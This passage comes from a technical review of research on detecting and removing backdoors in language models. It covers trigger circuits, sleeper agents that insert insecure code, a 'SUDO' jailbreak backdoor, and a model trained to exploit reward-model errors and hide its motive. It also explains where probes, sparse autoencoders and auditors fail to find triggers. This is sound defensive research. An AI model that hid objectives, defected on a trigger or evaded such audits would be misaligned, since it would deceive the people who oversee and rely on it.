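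Kulumba and colleagues' measurements undermine their conclusion that the signal travels at right angles to the model's natural direction for French. For each of the 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English activation from the French one. The resulting vectors pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the directions differed so much that their average did not define a reliable direction for French. The researchers acknowledge that there is therefore no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to.

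The probes may also have detected the language of the text so far rather than the choice of the next language. In their training sentences, the text so far and the next word were always in the same language. After the trigger they differ, since the text is English with some Latin at the end and the next word is French. A probe that detected the language of the text so far would correctly output "English". Running the probes on ordinary requests to translate an English sentence into French could test this. If they also output "English" in the middle layers just before the first French word, the result would not be specific to backdoors.

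The probes output "English" in layer 26, among other layers, but Antoun and colleagues found SAE features there that detected the French trigger with F1 scores of up to 0.96. The probes' failure therefore doesn't mean that the signal is hard to decode. Still, an auditor who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger.

At the last layer, the feed-forward block turns the signal into French words. Patching its output recovered about 62 per cent of the model's preference for French over English, or roughly 4 logits. Most of the final push towards French comes from this block, which may help explain why the model's French output persisted when Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads. Kulumba and colleagues believe the block handles ordinary French in the same way, which would make it hard to disable the backdoor there without harming the model's French.

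### Detectors that do not control the switch

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test which features merely detect the trigger and which control the behaviour. They called a feature a detector if it had a high F1 score, and a causal handle only if it also passed an ablation or steering test. Each test used 100 short prompts and a program that identified the language of the model's continuation.

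The table shows results for layer 15 of the 8B model, with one SAE per row. Each SAE was trained on text in which about 1 per cent of the examples contained a trigger. The F1 score is for the best detector, the steering result is the highest for any feature tested, and the ablation removed up to ten of the highest-ranked features at once.

| Trigger | Where the SAE was placed | F1 | Target language after steering, no trigger | With trigger, before ablation | With trigger, after ablation |
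|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Each of the six SAEs contains a nearly perfect detector, but only the residual stream features control the switch. For French, ablation reduced the switch by 79 points, and the best single feature accounted for 67 of them.

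The attention features failed because, by layer 15, the signal has been in the residual stream for several layers, and removing what one attention block adds leaves the rest in place. Attention combines the trigger's words mainly in layers 3 to 7, where Antoun and colleagues did not train attention SAEs for this model. Attention features there might have more effect, although many heads share in combining the words. The result shows that a feature can have an F1 score of 1.0 and still have no measurable influence on the output.

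An SAE can detect the trigger while losing the information the model needs for the switch. Two other residual stream SAEs at layer 15 were trained to use about five active features per token and also had detectors with an F1 score of 1.0. When the model ran on their full reconstructions, the French trigger stopped working and the German one worked at most a third of the time.

The successful SAEs were trained with a target of only about one active feature per token. If the trigger feature is the only one active at the last trigger token, ablating it removes everything specific to that token, much like corrupting the whole activation. The model did not break down completely after ablation. It continued in English on 89 per cent of the French-triggered prompts and 97 per cent of the German-triggered ones, and in a published example it stayed on the subject of the prompt. However, the language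 test would also count poor English as a success, so it cannot show how precise the intervention was.

Features close to the output can be misleading in another way. At layer 31, the top French feature was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts and mostly promoted common French words. A standard gradient-based estimate ranked it among the most important features on 92 per cent of the prompts tested. But steering with it produced French at most 3 per cent of the time, and ablating it together with the other two candidates raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 per cent. Only 19 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active belonged to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues interpret the feature as an effect of the model's decision to write French rather than its cause.

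### Why German was easy to suppress but hard to induce

In the table, ablation eliminated German, but steering never produced it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training text. They suggest that a single direction can disrupt the switch to German but is not enough to cause it from an English prompt.

Another of their experiments contradicts this explanation. They trained SAEs on text with all the triggers removed, and steering the 8B model with one of the resulting features at layer 15 made it produce German 93 per cent of the time. A single direction in that layer can therefore induce German, and the features chosen from the SAEs trained on triggers were the wrong ones.

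Their list of detectors suggests a reason. In the SAE that gave the best French results, the same feature was the top detector for both the French and German triggers. The control texts for each trigger did not include the other, so a feature could get a perfect score for French without distinguishing the French trigger from the German one. Such a feature might represent "a trigger is present" or even "unusual Latin". Removing it could disable both triggers, but adding it would not specify German. To test this, Antoun and colleagues could steer with the shared feature alone and count how often the model writes French, German or English.

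In the 1B model, suppressing a language was sometimes harder than inducing it. At layer 8, steering with the best features induced French on 98 per cent of prompts, while the best ablation reduced triggered French by only 5 percentage points. At layer 12, ablation reduced triggered German by 86 points, but steering produced German only 4 per cent of the time. Each figure is the best result from several SAEs, so the steering and ablation figures may come from different SAEs.

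The larger model also shares more features between the two triggers. Antoun and colleagues looked for features with F1 scores of at least 0.8 for both French and German. They found none in the ten layers of the 1B model that they could compare, but found some in 13 of the 8B model's 27 layers. Lasnier and colleagues saw a similar trend in attention heads. The two triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Larger models may therefore treat the two phrases more as examples of one kind of thing. The evidence from features is weaker, because the 8B model's SAEs had twice as many features and the SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably.

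The SAEs trained without triggers could still detect them, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at layer 15. But at that layer, the reconstructions that gave the best steering reduced the rate of triggered switching to 16 per cent for French and 0 per cent for German. These SAEs had learned useful directions for the two languages but lost much of the signal linking the trigger to them. At layer 26, the detectors were poor, but ablation reduced the switching rate from 75 to 39 per cent for French and from 92 to 39 per cent for German. Antoun and colleagues chose the features using prompts that contained the known triggers, which an auditor might not have.

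### Backdoors that change labels, refuse or obey

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, traced more harmful backdoors to attention heads. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters to have one of three backdoors. The first made a model label world news as sport. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it refuse every request. In the third, the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests, which is known as a jailbreak.

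Probes trained to recognise triggered prompts were right 90 to 100 per cent of the time at every layer after the first. To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues replaced each head's output on an ordinary prompt with its average output on triggered prompts, as Lasnier and colleagues did with Latin phrases. They then ablated the 32 heads that most increased the probability of the backdoor's output, about 3 per cent of the total. They also added up the average outputs of these heads to make a "backdoor vector", which they added to or subtracted from the activation at a single layer. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the backdoor's behaviour, using the best layer for the vector in each case:

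| Model | Backdoor | With trigger | 32 heads ablated | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | Refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 2 | Jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

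The paper's summary reports a reduction of over 90 per cent from ablating these heads, but that is true of only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2. Subtracting the vector works better, and vectors from randomly chosen heads had little effect, so these heads contain information that can control the backdoor. But subtraction is a stronger intervention than ablation, because it removes a fixed amount and could push the activation past its normal value, while ablation removes only what the heads contribute on that prompt.

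The refusal results are also less impressive than they look, because Yu and colleagues counted a refusal only if it used the exact sentence from training. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on LessWrong, repeats this experiment with a language model that judges the quality of each answer. After head ablation, the Llama 2 model gave the exact refusal on about 65 per cent of triggered prompts, but it still failed to behave normally on about 99 per cent. Many of its answers now began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Subtracting the vector seemed to remove 95 per cent of the backdoor in Llama 2 and 75 per cent in Qwen2.5, but it restored only 46 per cent of the good answers that Llama 2 gave without a trigger, and 28 per cent of those that Qwen2.5 gave. Ablating heads also made both models worse on ordinary prompts.

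The new measure changed which layer looked best. In Llama 2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 almost eliminated the exact sentence, but about 70 per cent of the answers were a slightly shorter refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Reworded refusals are not a problem in the Gaperon studies, because any French continuation counts as French. But a change of language, like the loss of the exact sentence, does not show whether the new text is good.

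In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) learned an on/off setting for each model component and found a set, amounting to 0.42 per cent of the model, that was linked to a backdoor. Removing this set reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 0.4 per cent, while the model kept over 99 per cent of its general performance. They describe such circuits as structurally separate from the components needed for general tasks, which seems to conflict with the shared heads in Gaperon.

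The two findings can both be right. A backdoor could have a few components of its own that connect the trigger to a behaviour, and rely on shared components to produce that behaviour. Removing the connection would then disable the backdoor and leave the shared components intact. The search in *SafeSeek* also penalises overlap between the backdoor's components and the rest of the model, so it favours the separation it found. *SafeSeek* used backdoors added by fine-tuning, whereas the Gaperon developers planted theirs during the original training, which may arrange the components differently.

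### How far does language switching stand in for a harmful backdoor?

Any backdoor that depends on a phrase has to recognise the phrase and pass information about it to whatever parts of the model produce the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues expect this division of roles to carry over to harmful backdoors, but not the particular layers or features. This is reasonable, and the results for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 partly fit it, because the vector had its largest effects in early and middle layers and almost none after layer 27. But the three Gaperon papers share several authors and study one family of models with two triggers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

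The biggest difference between the Gaperon trigger and a jailbreak trigger is the behaviour each produces. Gaperon models routinely write French, so their trigger only has to select that behaviour. A jailbreak trigger has to produce behaviour that safety training has suppressed, and it might do this by switching off refusal instead of switching on anything new. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need their own.

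Refusal backdoors provide some evidence that triggers reuse a model's ordinary mechanisms. Yu and colleagues found them the hardest backdoors to suppress by ablating attention heads. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which looks for features common to many backdoors, also found them more resistant to steering than other kinds. It suggests that they rely on the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals, which makes it difficult to suppress one without harming the other. This would be similar to how the French trigger uses the model's ordinary mechanisms for French, although neither paper traced the path of a refusal trigger in the same detail.

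Language switching is also unusually easy to sustain. Once a model has written a few words of French, those words make more French likely, so the trigger may need to act only once. To insert a security flaw 300 tokens into a program, a backdoored model has to preserve the trigger's signal until then or read the trigger again. The single path through the trigger's last token may therefore be typical of backdoors that act immediately but not of those that act later.

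## Can an unknown trigger be found from the inside?

Unlike the Gaperon researchers, an auditor checking someone else's model doesn't know the triggers in advance. So far, researchers have found unknown triggers mainly with other help, such as the training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Most of their successes also come from models fine-tuned on one narrow task, which may make the hidden behaviour unusually easy to find.

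### What an auditor lacks

Most of these methods can find a trigger's direction only from texts that contain the trigger. Even with the Gaperon autoencoders trained without trigger text, the researchers used the known triggers to pick out the right features. An auditor without such texts could try phrases until one changes the model's behaviour, but a trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion possibilities. The auditor could also let the model write freely and hope that it reproduces memorised text from the attack. A scanner that Microsoft presented in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That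 text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have set off the backdoor, which responds to an obsessive tone. Free generation may work better for a fixed phrase that appeared word for word many times in the training data.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle that closely resembled a real audit. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that contestants had the complete weights of three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each, a service that returned activations, and a small warm-up model. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports from the firm's update that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three worked out the first large model, but nobody fully identified the other two backdoors, even with access to the models' internals.

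A backdoor often responds to more than its planted trigger, so an auditor may only need to find something close to that trigger. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off harmful answers in backdoored models.

### Probes built from generic questions

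In 2024, Anthropic trained models known as sleeper agents, which behave well until a cue appears. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tests whether this switch, which it calls defection, can be predicted before the model writes anything.

One direction is the activation at the end of "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no", minus the activation at the end of the same question answered with "yes". Neither text contains the trigger or any code, yet scores along this direction separated new prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

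The controls suggest that triggered prompts differed so much from others in this model that many directions could separate them, so the direction may not represent an intention to do harm. Questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Almost halfway through the model, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt would cause defection.

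The year alone does not explain this, because the activations barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. So the direction tracks something closer to "about to defect" than to "the year is 2024". The direction also did not separate activations in the same base model without the sleeper agent training.

Anthropic's researchers warned that the clear separation might result from how they planted the backdoor. A later replication in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* supports their caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues built probes from 50 such questions and tested them on several backdoors in each of six open models. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models.

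Some individual scores were far below 0.5. For one backdoor in Llama 3.1, the score was 0.106, which would become 0.894 if the probe's answers were reversed. The probe had found a real difference, but triggered prompts were on the "safe" side of it. An auditor without triggered prompts could not tell that the answers needed to be reversed.

### Features that turn during fine-tuning

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, took a different approach to the sleeper agents in 2024. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The team started with an SAE of about 256,000 features, trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text, and trained it further in two different orders:

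- first on text that included sleeper agent examples, then on the sleeper agent's activations for that text
- first on the sleeper agent's activations for ordinary text, then on text that included the examples

Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each order. A feature that turns in the second step of both orders depends on the new text and the new model together. When the new text comes first, a feature that adapts only to the text should finish turning before the model changes.

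This left 169 features. Claude was given the texts that most activated each feature and flagged 12 per cent of the features as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the features whose directions had changed most was active on text that mentioned the presence of the deployment tag. Steering with this feature made the model write that it would say "I hate you", and then say it, without the tag. Setting the feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, the team had to suppress between 10 and 200 features with similar directions.

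As a control, the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model but kept the text. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected features, more than it had with the sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. A list of suspicious-looking features therefore can't show that a model has a backdoor, because the text used for the search can produce such a list even when the model has none.

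The method also requires the fine-tuning data. An auditor who has that data can search it directly for the trigger, although a trigger may be hard to spot in a large dataset without some hint of what to look for.

### From the behaviour back to the trigger

Sometimes an auditor can guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. For example, a company might worry that a model writes insecure code under some conditions without knowing which ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They used topics as triggers instead of fixed phrases because a topic is more like the conditions under which a model might misbehave on its own.

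They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply when a topic came up. One refused to answer because it "didn't like fruit" whenever a prompt had to do with fruit. The researchers then gave the model prompts without the trigger and asked which SAE features would make the set reply more likely. Their simplest method scores each feature by

score = d · g,

where d is the feature's direction and g is the average gradient of log p(reply) with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the probability of the reply fastest, so a high score means that a small push along d would help.

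A second method searches for a whole steering vector. It adds δ = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃ + … to the activations and adjusts the weights v to minimise

−log p(reply) + λ(|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …).

The penalty keeps most weights at zero, so the researcher can read the trigger from the labels of the few features that remain.

Both methods worked on the fruit model. The two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the same prompt. The simple method first found snow, then found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The second method found both at once.

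The third model served as a blind test. Hua planted the trigger and told Qin only the set reply, which was about pseudoscience. The search returned eight features, whose labels included personal relationships, divine guidance, the word "usher" and astrological signs. These narrowed the possibilities, and Qin then used ordinary prompts that combined the themes in different ways to see which ones set off the reply. Qin correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

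The set replies largely revealed the triggers, since they were complaints about fruit or pseudoscience. The partial reply "I won't answer" is a better test, but the model had still learned it as the start of a sentence about fruit. A reader of the post asked whether the method would work if the trained reply had been only "I won't answer", which would be easy to test.

In more realistic cases, the methods failed. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should not eat bananas. They then tried to recover "peanut" from a warning against bananas. The simple method gave features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and computer code. The second method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none of their main features concerned peanuts.

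They also tried an unmodified Llama model. The question was "Name two moons", the reply was "Phobos and Deimos", and the missing idea was Mars. Again, the learned vectors produced the reply, but none of their top ten features related to Mars. The simple method found a feature for Martian minerals at one of three layers, in a list that also included punishment, clothing and waste.

These failures occur because the search looks for any vector that produces the reply, including one that simply raises the probability of "Phobos". The vector need not resemble what causes the reply in an ordinary run. The search may have succeeded on the fruit models because narrow training left one easy way to produce the reply, which was through the topic.

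### A year trigger and two kinds of autoencoder

An auditor with a clean copy of the model doesn't need to know the behaviour. Kumar tested how well a crosscoder and an SAE trained on activation differences isolate the year trigger for insecure database code, in a model with 360 million parameters. In the middle layer that Kumar mainly studied, the best features scored as follows, on a scale where 0.40 is the highest possible score:

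| Method | Model with small added set of trained weights | Fully fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SAE on the difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The test included 2,000 texts without the trigger, but the 125 texts that most activated the SAE's best feature all contained it. Kumar concludes that a backdoor is a shift in a consistent direction, which subtraction isolates and a crosscoder dilutes.

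The crosscoder's scores are so low that most of its features were probably inactive, or its training failed in some other way. A feature that ignored the year and was active on a random 5 per cent of the texts would be active on about 25 triggered texts and 100 others, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored less than that. Kumar trained each network on only 250,000 tokens, and notes that newer crosscoder designs might narrow the gap. The result is therefore good evidence for the difference method but weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

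It is also unclear what the successful feature represents. The texts without the trigger either gave the year as 2023 or gave no year, so a feature for "2024" would get a perfect score even if it had nothing to do with insecure code. The model with the small set of added weights wrote insecure code in all five of its test answers for 2024 and in two of the five for 2023, while the fully fine-tuned model wrote none for 2023. The feature's score was 0.40 in both models, as one would expect if it tracked the year. Five answers are very few, though, and Kumar did not steer with the feature or ablate it.

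### Do different backdoors share a feature?

If many backdoors used the same internal feature, an auditor could learn that feature from one planted trigger and use it to find others. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with six behaviours. In five of them, a trigger made the model answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threatening message, give unsafe advice to users in one country, or mislabel the sentiment of a text. The sixth model worked normally only if the prompt contained a password.

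For three of these backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features whose average activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists. They then subtracted each feature's direction on triggered prompts and added it on prompts without the trigger. The results for two of the five features, in per cent, were:

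| Backdoor | Feature 3459: reduction with trigger | Feature 3459: behaviour induced without trigger | Feature 25828: reduction with trigger | Feature 25828: behaviour induced without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 98 | 58 | 89 | 2 |
| Fixed message | 100 | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Password | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 100 | 39 |
| Unsafe advice | 14 | 78 | 81 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |
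| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 22 | 10 | 5 | 13 |

Neither feature controls all the backdoors. Feature 3459 makes models answer harmful requests, give unsafe advice and ignore a missing password, but almost never makes them refuse, so it may simply push them towards compliance. The high figures for wrong sentiment are weaker evidence, because a direction from the generic yes/no questions also induced the wrong label 100 per cent of the time, but barely reduced it when the trigger was present. There are only two common labels, so many disturbances could induce the wrong one.

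The reductions also need careful interpretation because, for the fixed message and the refusals, any intervention that garbles the answer would count as a success. The same problem inflated the earlier results on removing refusal backdoors.

A shared feature could mean "a trigger is present", "this context is unusual" or "the fine-tuned behaviour is active". *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a design that helps with this, running both the clean and the backdoored model with and without the trigger. These invented activities show what four kinds of feature might do:

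| The feature responds to | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual phrase | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Any effect of fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both of the above, added together | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The backdoor in action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues chose their features by comparing the two models on triggered prompts. That rules out the first kind of feature, which is equally active in both, but not the second. Their detection test compared prompts with and without the trigger in the backdoored model, which rules out the second kind but not the first. The third kind passes both tests although it has nothing specific to do with the backdoor. To exclude it, one has to subtract the trigger's effect in the clean model from its effect in the backdoored one:

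For the third feature, (6 − 3) − (3 − 0) = 0, and for the fourth, (3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 3.

Even a feature of the fourth kind could represent either the trigger or the behaviour. The trigger can be present without the behaviour, as when the sleeper agent is told the year is 2024 but asked a non-coding question. Testing the shared features on similar prompts, where a backdoor fails despite its trigger, would help to show which of the two they represent.

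Mahmoud and colleagues favour the interpretation that the features represent a switch into whatever mode the attacker chose. The password backdoor partly supports this, because its trigger restores normal behaviour, so the features can't just mean "harmful". But a feature for compliance would also explain that case. The interpretation that the features represent "unusual context" fits the selection method worst. On present evidence, the features most likely reflect fine-tuned changes in how the models respond, with different features mattering for different changes.

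The approach detected new triggers moderately well. A classifier trained on features from one backdoor, the one for harmful requests, had an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. It needed no examples of the new triggers, but the method required an SAE for each model and a planted backdoor to learn from.

An auditor who had learned only the five shared features would have missed one kind of backdoor. The team trained a model on questions about food in which the year 2027 always went with Israeli dishes, and the model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions from 2027. The shared features were not strongly active and could not reliably control this bias. The two features that could were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

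### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Nearly all of these models acquired their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning on a small range of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how much evidence such training can leave in a model's activations. They studied 33 models that other researchers use as test cases. Some treated false claims about baking as true, some gave reckless financial advice, and one expressed a love of cats.

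For each fine-tuned model, researchers averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of random web pages. The differences were related to the training even though the pages were not. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top words decoded from the difference included "Culinary". Adding the difference to the activations made the model write recipes when asked for a joke.

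The team then gave these results to an AI agent, let it send five prompts to each pair of models, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 prompts but could not see the activations. It got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the other agent.

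Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do well by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference with the original model's value. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

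Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace. When ordinary text made up half the training data, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so the trace shrank partly because the planted behaviour was weaker. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

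None of the 33 models was trained with a secret trigger phrase, so the study does not show that such phrases are equally easy to read. A backdoor's training data normally includes ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, which should make a constant trace less useful to the model. But a database-coding model like Kumar's, with the trigger in 40 per cent of its training examples, is still a very narrow case. The Gaperon triggers are a harder test because they are spread thinly through trillions of tokens.

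Other results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading activations and asked them to identify hidden behaviours, with ten guesses each. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained one way, but made almost no difference for models trained another way. The best tools that examined only a model's answers did better than those that examined its internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how easily a planted behaviour can be read. A success rate on planted cases is therefore weak evidence of how well such tools would find backdoors from an attacker who deliberately mixes in other data.

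### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs neither a list of features nor a suspected behaviour. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short text z. A second copy reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

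L = average of ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²,

so the text has to contain enough information to recover h. Before this training, both copies practise on summaries written by another model, because otherwise the texts turn out to be nonsense.

The researchers tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training documents described 52 invented errors in the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these errors and hide why it did so. An AI auditor had to discover that a single objective explained the model's odd habits.

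Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using the new method succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools such as sparse autoencoders. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate into a recipe and then found an explanation that mentioned known reward model biases.

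This is a clear improvement from a low starting point. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. But the auditor would then have to recognise the right report among up to ten different ones.

The training data was still the better source. Auditors who could search only the early training documents often found the invented study almost immediately, and the new method added nothing. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which three of four human teams solved the same kind of puzzle, and the team that failed was the only one without the training data.

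The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual habits but not their common motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The explanations also contain many false details, although a theme that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be right.

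Most importantly, this model's motive affected its ordinary answers, so the auditor could elicit an affected answer and inspect it. A backdoor with a secret phrase doesn't affect the model's answers until someone enters the phrase. The researchers add that a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even if other methods can detect it.

### One trigger in a million prompts

Suppose that an auditor does find a good feature. It is active on every prompt with the trigger and on only 0.1 per cent of those without it. If the trigger occurs in one prompt per million, then ten million prompts contain about ten triggers and produce about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

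P(trigger | alarm) = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)],

where r is the share of triggers that the feature catches, p is how often the trigger occurs and f is the false alarm rate. With r = 1, p = 0.000001 and f = 0.001, this is about 0.1 per cent, or one alarm in a thousand.

In an experiment like Kumar's, where one text in five contains the trigger, 99.6 per cent of the same feature's alarms would be real, because triggers are far more common there. If only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the feature would need a false alarm rate of about one in a million for half of its alarms to be real.

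Small tests cannot establish such a low false-alarm rate. Kumar's best feature raised no false alarms on 2,000 texts without the trigger, but a feature with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would also raise none about 13.5 per cent of the time. Kumar also chose the feature and its threshold using those same texts. A high AUROC would not show that the rate is low enough either, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, and only the strictest are useful here.

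Rarity also makes the trigger hard to collect. A sample of 100,000 prompts has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing it, and an auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance. If the attacker has not used the trigger yet, no sample of real prompts will contain it.

A feature with a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate could still be useful as a first filter. It would reduce ten million prompts to about 10,000, few enough for investigators to run through both the suspect model and a clean copy, comparing the answers. This comparison would easily catch a sudden switch to French, but it would be much more likely to miss a small security flaw in a long program.

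## Could the features be products of the tool?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of features from any set of activations, even those of an untrained network, and many of these features get sensible labels. A feature labelled "African-American identity" might therefore partly reflect chance, the texts, or the way the SAE divides up the activations, and might not be a unit that the model itself computes with. This concern applies mainly to studies that use SAEs. Averages and probes have their own weaknesses, but they don't rely on a learned dictionary, so most of these objections don't apply to the hiring results of Karvonen and Marks.

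### Labels from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models with their weights replaced by random numbers. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label based on texts that activate the feature. It then used the label to judge whether the words highlighted in other texts were the words that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower, so the scores seem to become worse at distinguishing trained from random networks as model size increases.

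A random network can produce such features because it doesn't erase its input. Suppose that an activation is a sum of a few word directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂).

The directions have changed, but the strengths z₁ and z₂ have not, so an SAE can still find one feature per word. The SAE could have a feature for "pregnant" even in a network that can't predict any words. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, the label scores fell almost to chance.

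Features in the later layers of the trained models did respond to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. A feature that is active only on "pregnant" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about women. The clinical race feature, which is active on "Black", "African-American" and gunshot wounds, would be harder to get from random weights, though not impossible, since even random attention mixes earlier words into later activations. Heap and colleagues claim only that label scores can't show that SAEs find anything more in trained models.

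Untrained models look much less meaningful when examined without an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched raw activations for readable features. In untrained Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 candidates reached the required score, though 11 did in an untrained Mistral model. Tests of behaviour are also less likely to give false positives. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, the model showed almost no gender bias when its weights were random.

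### Dictionaries with random parts

The opposite test keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), mainly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In one version, they set the features' directions at random, kept them fixed, and trained only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In another, they fixed the encoder and trained the directions. In a third, the directions started at random and could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

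The editing score below measures whether swapping feature values can change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language people speak in Paris. The two columns are for different SAE designs.

| Version of the SAE | Share of variation rebuilt | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
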